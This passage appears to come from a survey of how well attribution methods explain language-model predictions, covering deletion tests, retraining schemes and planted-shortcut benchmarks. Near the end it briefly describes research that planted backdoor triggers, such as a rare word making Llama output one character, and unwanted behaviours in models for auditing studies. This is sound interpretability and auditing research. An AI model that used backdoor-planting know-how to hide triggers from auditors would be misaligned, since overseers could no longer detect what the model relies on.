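If the test removes one word at a time, the removal scores (0, 0 and 0.4) predict every fall exactly and get a perfect 0, while the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5 and 0.4) get 0.17. If it removes two words at a time, the Shapley values still get 0.17, but the removal scores get a worse 0.33, because they predict that removing both "awful" and "dreadful" will change nothing, when it lowers the model's score by 1.

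Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of these three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight published tests in one common form, which makes it easier to see what claim each one checks. Some tests check whether the scores predict changes in the output. Others check whether disturbing the top words changes the output, or whether the top words are enough without the rest. A list of scores doesn't itself include any of these claims, so whoever picks the test also decides which claim the explanation is judged on.

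Shanklin and colleagues conclude that each test measures its own claim exactly, so bad measurement doesn't explain why the tests disagree. The example supports this conclusion, since every number in the table above is correct. A benchmark result such as "LIME beats the gradient on comprehensiveness" therefore shows that LIME comes closer than the gradient to one definition of importance. Methods that share a test's definition have a built-in advantage on that test.

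The logical end point is to drop the attribution method and search directly for the words that score best on the test. Hase and colleagues tried this with BERT on six datasets and allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Even random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10 comparisons in their main results. On sentence pairs, keeping only LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 20 percentage points, while keeping only the words from random search raised it by 1.5 points. A search that starts from ten sets of words and changes them step by step did even better.

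Hase and colleagues recommend that developers use that search if they trust the test. This is consistent, because someone who wants the smallest extract that keeps the prediction can search for it directly. But a search can also find a fragment that makes the model very confident for reasons that have little to do with how it handled the full review. The danger depends on how sensibly the model responds to fragments.

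### Damaged text and retraining

Deletion tests feed the model off-distribution inputs, just as removal methods do, so a fall in confidence may come from the missing evidence or from the damage to the text. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that nobody can separate the two causes without training a new model. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is nothing to separate, because removing the words changed the output. They are concerned instead about the influence of the random seed, as in the example with "decent", because people expect a test of an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

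They measured how much this matters by adding cut-down examples to BERT's training, the fix described earlier for removal methods. The comprehensiveness of random search fell from 56 to 32 points on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and it also fell on the other datasets. On sentence pairs, sufficiency got worse by 17 points. Explanations of standard models score better on these tests because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes the model's confidence to one extreme. The ranking of methods can also change. On the Wikipedia questions, LIME was 4 points behind random search with the standard model and 5 points ahead with the model trained on cut-down examples, although each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

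ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", takes retraining further. The 2018 paper introduced it for image classifiers, but the steps are the same for text:

1. Compute attribution scores for every example in the training and test data.
2. Remove a fixed share of the highest-scored features from each example.
3. Train a new model on what is left, five times over.
4. Measure the new models' accuracy on test examples cut in the same way. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the scores.

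The new models were trained on many cut-down inputs, so the fall in performance can't be due to unfamiliarity with such inputs. This approach takes a lot of computation, because comparing five methods at nine levels of removal requires 225 training runs, and each method must first score the whole training set.

Redundant words cause trouble here too. If the test removes "awful" from every review, the retrained model can learn to use "dreadful" instead, and its accuracy hardly changes even if the original model relied entirely on "awful". According to the 2018 paper, accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. A recursive version of ROAR for text addresses this by computing new scores after each round of retraining. Once the retrained model depends on "dreadful", the new scores should rank that word first, and the next round removes it. From the second round on, however, the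 scores explain a retrained model rather than the original one.

Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than random scores on ROAR. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this to the signs of the scores. Suppose a method scores every word in a set of film reviews perfectly. In the reviews the classifier calls positive, the test removes words like "great" and leaves the occasional "dull". In the negative ones, it removes "dull" and leaves "great". A retrained model can then learn that "great" means a negative review. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the perfect scores poorly.

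One possible repair is to remove features by the absolute value of their scores. The other is to keep only the highest-scored features, retrain on those, and count high accuracy as good. Cai and colleagues tested both on image classifiers. When they removed 90% of the features with standard ROAR, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random. When they kept the top 10% instead, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets. They also made retraining about 100 times faster by updating only the model's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes over it.

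The main evidence for the repaired test is that it ranks Integrated Gradients highest, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. This is weak evidence because the ranking itself is in dispute. Their test also favors Integrated Gradients by filling removed features with the same baseline that the method uses. On SwinT, an image transformer, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random, perhaps because of saturation or because opposite effects cancelled along its integration path.

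Keeping the top features can leak the answer too. A useless method could highlight "the" whenever the classifier predicts "positive" and "of" whenever it predicts "negative". A model retrained on those words alone would match the classifier almost perfectly, although neither word affects the classifier's predictions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also biased towards blurry attributions. That finding concerns images, and the equivalent in a sentence isn't obvious.

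F-Fidelity, a test from 2025, fine-tunes the existing model to handle damaged inputs instead of training one from scratch, then runs the deletion test on the fine-tuned version. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object in *ICE* that this measures whether an explanation *would* be faithful if the model understood damaged text, while an auditor wants to know about the model as deployed. The objection applies even more strongly to ROAR. If a deployed classifier relies on the name "eastwood", fine-tuning it on reviews without the name could weaken the shortcut the auditor is looking for.

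The objection no longer applies if the developer trains on cut-down texts from the start and deploys that model, as Hase and colleagues propose, because the model being tested is then the one people use. For a model already in use, the developer has to either test it on cut-down texts unlike those it was trained on or test a different model that was trained on such texts.

### Tests that remove words at random

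Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores only to pick the top k tokens, so a score of 0.9 and a score of 0.5 count the same if both make the cut. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are versions for text generators that use the whole set of scores, each between 0 and 1. For sufficiency, the test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. For comprehensiveness, it drops each token with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the formulas:

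Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_drop / H₀

Each H is a distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original text and on an altered one:

H = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. H₀ is the distance after zeroing every embedding, H_keep is the distance after keeping the tokens that drew a "keep", and H_drop is the distance after dropping those that drew a "drop". A higher score is better on both measures.

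Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on Soft-NS by giving high scores to everything, because the test then keeps more of the text. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had 0.089, and value zeroing, which blanks out a token inside the model and measures the effect, kept 8 and had 0.032. The only method in the comparison to beat random scores was Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and had 0.138.

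Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Take two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. With α = ½ the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, averaging 0.7, and with α = 2 they become 0.66 and 0.06, averaging 0.36. The tokens stay in the same order, and the test keeps the same expected share of the text for every method. They repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

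After the correction, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but none was consistently best. Averaged over five datasets, the eight methods scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on one model and between 0.42 and 0.47 on the other, and only gradient times input was in the top three on both, so the ranking is little help in choosing between them.

Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness for both models. On one, it leads by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, it leads by 0.919 to 0.887, but a dataset of yes/no questions dominates that average because its values are much larger than those of the other four datasets. Attention and value zeroing rank below random scores in that average, but they lead when the dataset is excluded, with about 0.57 to Grad-ELLM's 0.55.

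The methods beat random scores only when the target is above about half the text, a more worrying finding for anyone who reads only the top few words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

The correction does not fix the damage to the text. Although the test is called "soft", every altered copy still has some embeddings set entirely to zero, and zeros were one of the worse ways to remove words in experiments by Hase and colleagues. Huang and Chan acknowledge this problem. Their finding also casts doubt on HETA's large lead on Soft-NC, unless the methods in that comparison happened to have similar average scores.

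### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty's framework, ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), changes two things about the sufficiency test. It compares the top words with random words from the same text, and it repeats the comparison with different ways of removing the rest. It starts from the share of the prediction that survives:

share kept = (f(top words kept) − f(empty text)) / (f(x) − f(empty text))

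Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels as positive with probability 0.78. With an empty text, the probability is 0.50. Attention gives its highest scores to "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else leaves "gorgeous seductive", and the probability is 0.72:

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

The other removal method replaces the missing words with words from other reviews, excluding any that would reveal the label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability is 0.61, and the share kept is 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39. The explanation now looks half as good, although the model, the sentence and the highlighted words are the same.

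ICE then draws 50 random sets of words of the same size and reports the win rate, the percentage of sets that the explanation beats. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" have a win rate of 92% under deletion (46 of the 50 sets), but only 68% under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and below 50% anti-faithful.

The ICE paper presents the comparison with random words as something that ERASER lacks. This is a little unfair, since DeYoung and colleagues report random scores for every dataset in ERASER. ICE adds a comparison for each text, with a test of statistical significance.

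Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment covers seven language models, from GPT-2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on four tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, sentence pairs and news topics. They selected the top 20% of tokens by attention and by gradients. In the deletion test, these tokens did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Most of the 18 used gradient scores, which often ranked function words such as "a" highest. However, about half of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, which is closer to matching random words than to doing worse.

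The removal method made a large difference in some cases. For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under replacement, while that of gradients barely changed, from about 84% to about 83%. A developer would therefore choose attention when testing with deletion but reject it when testing with replacement. On long reviews, win rates were usually higher under replacement. Attention's win rate for the same model rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles one. Other win rates were stable, such as attention's for Qwen on sentence pairs, which was 77.3% under deletion and 77.5% under replacement.

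Switching from deletion to replacement moved five of the 28 comparisons for attention past the 55% line. The most quoted case is therefore extreme, and most conclusions stay the same.

Basu and Chakraborty advise developers to use at least two removal methods and to treat any gap between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which methods count. When they replaced missing words with an unknown-word token on GPT-2, attention's win rate on short reviews fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. They exclude this method for text generators because it produces degenerate outputs. They are probably right, but another team could choose different methods and get a different gap.

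Attention's win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On short film reviews, it ranged from 43% to 73% for GPT-2 across five ways of asking for the sentiment. With the wording that gave 73%, GPT-2 was right only 52% of the time, so that win rate came from a model that could barely do the task.

The label "anti-faithful" is also stronger than the test can support. ICE measures what happens when a model keeps only the top words, so it defines importance the way sufficiency does. In the review with "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", "slow" is the only word whose removal alone changes the model's score, and the removal scores correctly reflect this. But keeping only "slow" preserves 0.4 of 1.4, or 29% of the score, while keeping only "awful" or only "dreadful" preserves 71%. "Slow" never beats a random word, so ICE gives correct removal scores a win rate of 0%. Some of the 18 failures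 may have the same cause, since gradients also describe small changes to the full text. A method that ranks "a" above "gorgeous" in a model that ignores "a" is still wrong, but the win rate alone can't distinguish that error from a different definition of importance.

ICE is more convincing as a check on large raw scores. In a separate experiment on the written reasoning steps of larger models, Basu and Chakraborty found cases where removing the supposedly important steps had a huge effect, but so did removing random ones. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 and the win rate was 20%. When removing almost any step ruins the answer, high comprehensiveness doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

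### Do the tests themselves work?

The different definitions of faithfulness matter more because the tests don't all favor the same method in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a 2023 paper by Barr and colleagues, compares tests on tabular classification and finds that they disagree, so users can't tell which explanation is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study that borrowed reliability checks from psychology and found that tests for image explanations don't all measure the same thing.

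A test can also give similar scores to very different explanations. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared three ways of explaining ChatGPT's predictions: removing words, LIME, and asking ChatGPT itself. The three disagreed strongly about which words mattered, yet they got nearly equal scores for faithfulness. The tests may have been unable to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three explanations may have been mediocre and a much better one exists, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. The small classifier suggests a third possibility, that explanations can pick different words and score equally well when those words can replace each other, as "awful" and "dreadful" do with identical scores on every test in this section.

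To check a test properly, researchers need explanations they already know to be good or bad. One approach counts how often a test prefers a supposedly faithful explanation to a random one. Basu and Chakraborty summarise Zaman and Srivastava's 2025 paper, "A causal lens for evaluating faithfulness metrics", as showing that no single faithfulness measure works across all tasks.

Intervening inside the model can also provide a firmer standard. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small and short film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the numbers at one layer into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sentiment from these features, and scored each feature's contribution to the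 probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

One experiment tested what a feature does inside GPT-2 by switching it off or turning it up, a technique called steering. It measured how this changed the difference between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. If the attribution scores are right, features with large scores should have large effects.

With a small neural network as the probe, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated much less with the size of the steering effects, at 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. None of the three was distinguishable from chance at predicting the effect's direction, towards "wonderful" or "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. This counts against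 Kamp and colleagues' argument that a method is more likely to be right if others confirm it.

But the attribution scores explain the probe, while steering measures what GPT-2 does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because they care about the language model. They also tested a linear probe, for which SHAP gives exact Shapley values and the other two methods give identical scores. The correlation with the size of the steering effects was still only 0.26, so errors in computing the scores can't be the reason. The probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use in the same way to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The result is a good reason to be cautious about explaining a model through a probe, but it is much weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the function it is applied to.

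Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, then checked whether the features that had changed got higher scores than those that hadn't. SHAP scored the changed feature higher 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was 52%. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

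The result of a steering test can also depend on which tokens are steered. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered GPT-2 at only the last token, where they had computed the attribution scores, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was statistically significant for the neural-network probe, but it was not significant when they steered at every token.

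## Tests with a planted answer

In a deletion test, nobody knows in advance which words the model relied on. Researchers can solve this by training a model to follow a rule they chose, for example that any review containing a certain made-up token is negative. They then check which attribution methods give that token the highest score. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because researchers know what the model relies on, which they cannot learn from words marked by people.

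### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues worked out a procedure for text classifiers in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that a model might learn.
2. Add examples that follow the shortcut to a real dataset, and build a test set in which every example follows it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data really uses the shortcut.
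5. Rank the tokens of every test example with each attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The tests used three planted shortcuts. In the single-token shortcut, "#0" in a text means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, these tokens determine the label only if another special token appears in the same text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label.

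To make an example, they insert the tokens at random positions in a random text and give it the label the rule requires, regardless of its content. The new examples make each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also insert one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone doesn't predict the label.

Step 4 has two checks. The model trained on the mixed data should get almost every example in the new test set right, which shows that it learned the rule. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same test set, which shows that the other words don't help. BERT and a BiLSTM passed both checks, scoring at least 99.7% on the first and 50% on the second. Planting the shortcut lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.6 points or less, so they could still classify normal reviews.

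For a shortcut of k tokens, precision at k is the share of those tokens that a method ranks in its top k, averaged over the test set. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked shortcut token. If the shortcut consists of "#0" and "#1", and a method ranks the words of a text as "#1", "film", "#0", "dull", its precision at 2 for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 3.

### Which methods found the tokens

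Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested three shortcuts in each dataset, for a total of nine tests per model. The table gives the range of precision for one version of each method.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
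| Average of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients (mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm finds nearly all the planted tokens, while gradient times input finds the single token in only 29% of the short reviews. The order is largely reversed for the LSTM. Gradient times input always finds the token when only one is planted, while the gradient norm scores about 0.5 on all six two-token tests, the score for finding one token and missing the other. Random rankings of the LSTM's inputs score 0.10 or less.

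A method's settings can matter as much as the method. For BERT on long reviews with a single planted token, Integrated Gradients has a precision of 0.28 with padding tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.99 with mask tokens. On short reviews, padding tokens do best with 0.79, followed by mask tokens with 0.71 and zeros with 0.29, so a developer can't assume that the best baseline on one dataset will be the best on another. LIME also depends on the number of copies it uses. On toxic comments, its precision for BERT's single token rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

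Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm lowers the precision from almost 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages in an earlier study, found planted tokens in short reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

They recommend the gradient norm for BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. But each result comes from a single trained model, so the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

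### Misses with the wrong sign

The mean ranks show where the planted token went when a method missed it. On long reviews, averaging BERT's gradient put the single token first 41% of the time, yet its mean rank was 132. In the other 59% of reviews, its average position must therefore have been about 223:

0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 223 ≈ 132

That is close to last place in a review of this length. Gradient times input shows the same pattern on short reviews. It ranked the token first 29% of the time, but the token's mean rank was 17. When the method missed, the token therefore averaged 23rd or 24th place in texts of little more than 20 tokens.

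As with "eastwood", a token ranked last can have a large negative score. Both methods apparently gave the planted token an extreme score nearly every time, but often with the wrong sign. A developer who looked for large scores of either sign might have found that token.

BERT's architecture probably explains this. Before its first attention layer, BERT normalises each embedding by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their spread. Adding a constant to every number in the embedding, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore doesn't change the later layers' output. This means that the gradient's average must be 0, and so must gradient times input, summed over the embedding. For example, an embedding of (3, 2, 1) could have a gradient of (1, −2, 1). The gradient's L1 norm is 4, but its average is 0, and gradient times input is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. On a computer, rounding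 errors would leave tiny scores with arbitrary signs, and these would tend to be largest for the tokens with the largest gradients.

This would also explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT tests. Shrinking the embeddings towards zero would change the gradients' length but not their direction. The explanation works only if Bastings and colleagues took the gradients before the normalisation. They suggest instead that BERT's results differ from the LSTM's because BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. If the normalisation is the cause, taking the gradients after it could change which method scores highest.

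### Labels that depend only on the planted cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make it harder for a model to rely on anything but the planted cue. They keep each original label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the resulting label. Without the cue, no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the original text doesn't help predict the resulting label, so a model that gets 97% right must be using the cue.

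Zhou and colleagues object that some earlier tests don't guarantee that the answer key is correct. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained image models and believed they knew which features were more important to them. But a model could have reached the same accuracy by relying on the background alone, which would make the answer key wrong. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use a cue's absence. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can predict "negative" because the watermark is missing, which leaves nothing in the image to highlight. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues avoids this problem because most of their training texts have no planted token, so its absence doesn't reveal the label.

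Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. These articles received 8.6% of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. As in the attention debate, part of the reason may be that a BiLSTM mixes information from neighbouring words.

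In another version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label. One trained model put nearly all its attention on them. Over 11 training runs, however, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Someone who had trained only that one model would have concluded that attention works very well, which is a reason to repeat tests like those of Bastings and colleagues with several random seeds.

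### Networks built by hand

Researchers can set a network's weights themselves instead of training it and checking what it learned. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this for small networks that each perform one operation, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. They compare the tests to unit tests in software, which check one function at a time.

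Knowing every weight in a network doesn't settle what the right attribution scores are. In one of the test networks, a switch changes how much another feature adds to the output. Suppose the feature adds 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on, and the switch does nothing by itself. The answer key is calculated by turning on the switch before adding the feature, so the switch gets 0 and the feature gets 3. The correct Shapley values are 1 for the switch and 2 for the feature, but the test counts them as errors.

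For the network in which one feature cancels another, the answer key uses the opposite order. If the first feature is worth 1 and the second cancels it, the key gives them 1 and −1. Shapley values give 0.5 and −0.5, while a gradient method that finds no slope gives both 0. Estimated Shapley values came closest to the key in this test, with an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. In the test with the switch, Integrated Gradients had no error and estimated Shapley values had an error of 0.073. The order used in the answer key therefore affects which method scores best.

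The tests are more convincing when every reasonable definition gives the same answer. One network has inputs that cannot affect its prediction, so their scores should be 0. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this network. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. With the correct settings, the error was 0.

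### Planted cues in text generators

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, come closest to the "eastwood" case. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original name in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name reduced the model's accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%.

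They then scored the same reviews with the planted name and with a random name, and measured how well each method's scores distinguished the two. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did better than Integrated Gradients. Head-based Token Attribution finds the attention heads that contribute most to a label and traces their output back to the tokens. It requires one forward pass, while they ran LIME with 3,000. They designed it after studying the heads that process this shortcut, so its good result here is less surprising than it would be on a new shortcut.

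Lee and colleagues planted a trigger in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. Whenever a prompt contains the rare word "Bumfuzzle", the model responds with a single Chinese character. They trained one version to keep its normal abilities and another to respond more reliably to the trigger, which weakened those abilities. The table shows roughly what share of the positive attribution the trigger received.

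| Method | Version with normal abilities | Version trained harder on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, but the scores differ greatly. The lower scores aren't necessarily wrong, since the drop from 1.000 to 0.078 for removal suggests that other words also affect the first model's output. Removal also has an advantage in this test, because the trigger is a single word and deleting it switches the response off.

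A planted answer can also go in the prompt instead of the training data. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models worked examples that fit two rules, plus one that fits only the correct rule. For example, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. When a model answers a new question correctly, an attribution method should rank the decisive example among the two most important.

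Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Removing whole examples generally worked best, which they call somewhat obvious, since no model can infer the rule without the decisive example. The gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients. No method worked reliably across tasks and models, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models. Some methods often failed even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt.

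### Highlighting a cue that the model ignores

A method may give a planted token a high score just because the token stands out. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) checked for this in images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a classifier to respond to small patches, such as a smiley face that makes it predict "bullfrog" for any photograph. They then compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using the model. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector.

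Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two explanations by training models to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the training images, a watermark appeared mostly on dogs, equally often on both animals, or never. The models in the first group learned to use it, and their performance dropped when it no longer matched the animal. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave its area, while the training condition explained at most 3%.

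These methods would have passed a test that included only the first group. Tests on text could have the same weakness, because "#0" and "Bumfuzzle" are strange tokens, and a method that favours strange tokens would do well. Every text in the test sets of Bastings and colleagues contains planted tokens that matter, so the results can't rule this out. Eshuijs and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing one name with another. A stricter control would be to test a model trained on data where the same tokens have no connection to the labels.

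### From planted cues to natural ones

A developer wants to find cues like "eastwood", which nobody planted. A test with planted tokens helps only if the model uses those tokens, and the accuracy checks establish this only in part. Suppose "#1" adds 6 to the logit for "positive" and "awful" subtracts 2. The model still gets the example right, even though "awful" affects the logit. The checks therefore justify judging whether a method ranks the planted tokens at the top, but not judging the exact scores it gives to tokens further down. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the rule always contradicts the original label, and got very similar results.

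Random labels, as in the beer reviews, make the answer more certain, but a model trained on them learns only to detect the cue. The two versions of Llama show the same trade-off, because the trigger's share is easier to interpret in the version that has lost more of its normal abilities.

Natural cues are also more complex than planted ones. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted appear in about a sixth of the training texts and always predict the label. An actor's name is rarer, appears in some bad reviews as well as good ones, and often comes with real praise. Weak cues can still influence a model. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted a name in 0.1% of reviews and let 20% of those reviews have the opposite label, accuracy on reviews that contradicted the cue fell by 4 points. But their comparison of attribution methods used names that always matched the label.

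Casper and colleagues also tried a more natural cue, an object that already appeared in some photographs. For example, they relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". These cues worked on 31% to 43% of new images, compared with 92% to 98% for the patches, but the researchers tested the attribution methods only on patches. *AuditBench* (2026) planted 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour in 56 language models and found that auditors detected them more easily when the models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations.

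The method that does best on one kind of model does not always do best on another. BERT and the LSTM gave different results even though the datasets and shortcuts were the same. Results were more consistent across transformers. Integrated Gradients trailed simpler methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and often on the six models tested by Ye and colleagues, which is a reason to distrust its usual settings on language models. The evidence that the gradient norm is the best choice is weaker, since neither Eshuijs and colleagues nor the Llama test included it.

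Defenders of planted tests accept many of these limits. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that only synthetic models guarantee known behaviour. *AttributionLab* (2023) presents its synthetic setting as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment. Defenders usually reply to critics that a method that misses an easy planted cue is unlikely to find a subtle natural one.

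That is reasonable if the planted and natural cues are of the same kind. But if a planted token appears twice in every text and one copy is enough to decide the label, removing one token at a time misses it, just as it missed "awful" and "dreadful". The same method would detect a much weaker cue that appears only once. The result also depends on the model, since gradient times input would have failed a test on BERT and passed one on the LSTM. A failure is therefore evidence against a method with particular settings, on a particular kind of model and cue. A pass is weaker evidence, because the natural cue may be harder to find.

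Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. A developer worried about "eastwood" could plant another rare name in a few dozen positive reviews, retrain the classifier, and see which methods rank the name highly. A second copy, trained with the name equally common in positive and negative reviews, would reveal false alarms. This takes two extra training runs, which is practical for a model the size of BERT. Developers who can't retrain a model can still plant an answer in the prompt. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned their models for the task, but reached the same overall conclusions without fine-tuning. However, a planted prompt tests whether a method can trace how the model uses its context, so it may not show whether the method can detect a preference learned in training, such as one for a director's name.

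## Human judgement as a standard

Showing attribution scores to people seems simpler than planting an answer, which takes extra training runs or specially written prompts. Some researchers check whether a method picks the words that people would have picked, which measures plausibility. Others check whether the scores help people do something, such as predict a model's next answer or find a fault, which measures usefulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

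### Comparing scores with human highlights

Annotators produce human highlights by labelling each text in a dataset and marking the words that justify the label. Many papers call these words "rationales". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, advise against using that term for a model's highlights because it implies that the model chose them with human-like intentions.

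Basu and Chakraborty compare the two sets of words with a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

Here A is the set of tokens the attribution method ranks highest (the top 20% in the experiment), and H is the set of tokens people marked. Suppose a method picks four tokens of a 20-token review, annotators marked three, and two tokens are in both sets. Together the sets contain five different tokens, so the IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. If the annotators had marked ten tokens, no choice of four could score above 0.4, so the score also depends on how many tokens people mark.

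Other researchers ask people which attribution looks better. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), 88 machine-learning practitioners compared attributions for generated text and chose the one that seemed to match the model better. They narrowly preferred a version that uses BERT to measure changes in the output over one that uses log-probabilities (the 95% confidence interval for the BERT version's share of the votes is 50% to 65%). People cannot see a model's computation by looking at coloured words, so this study, too, measures plausibility.

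### The film's title

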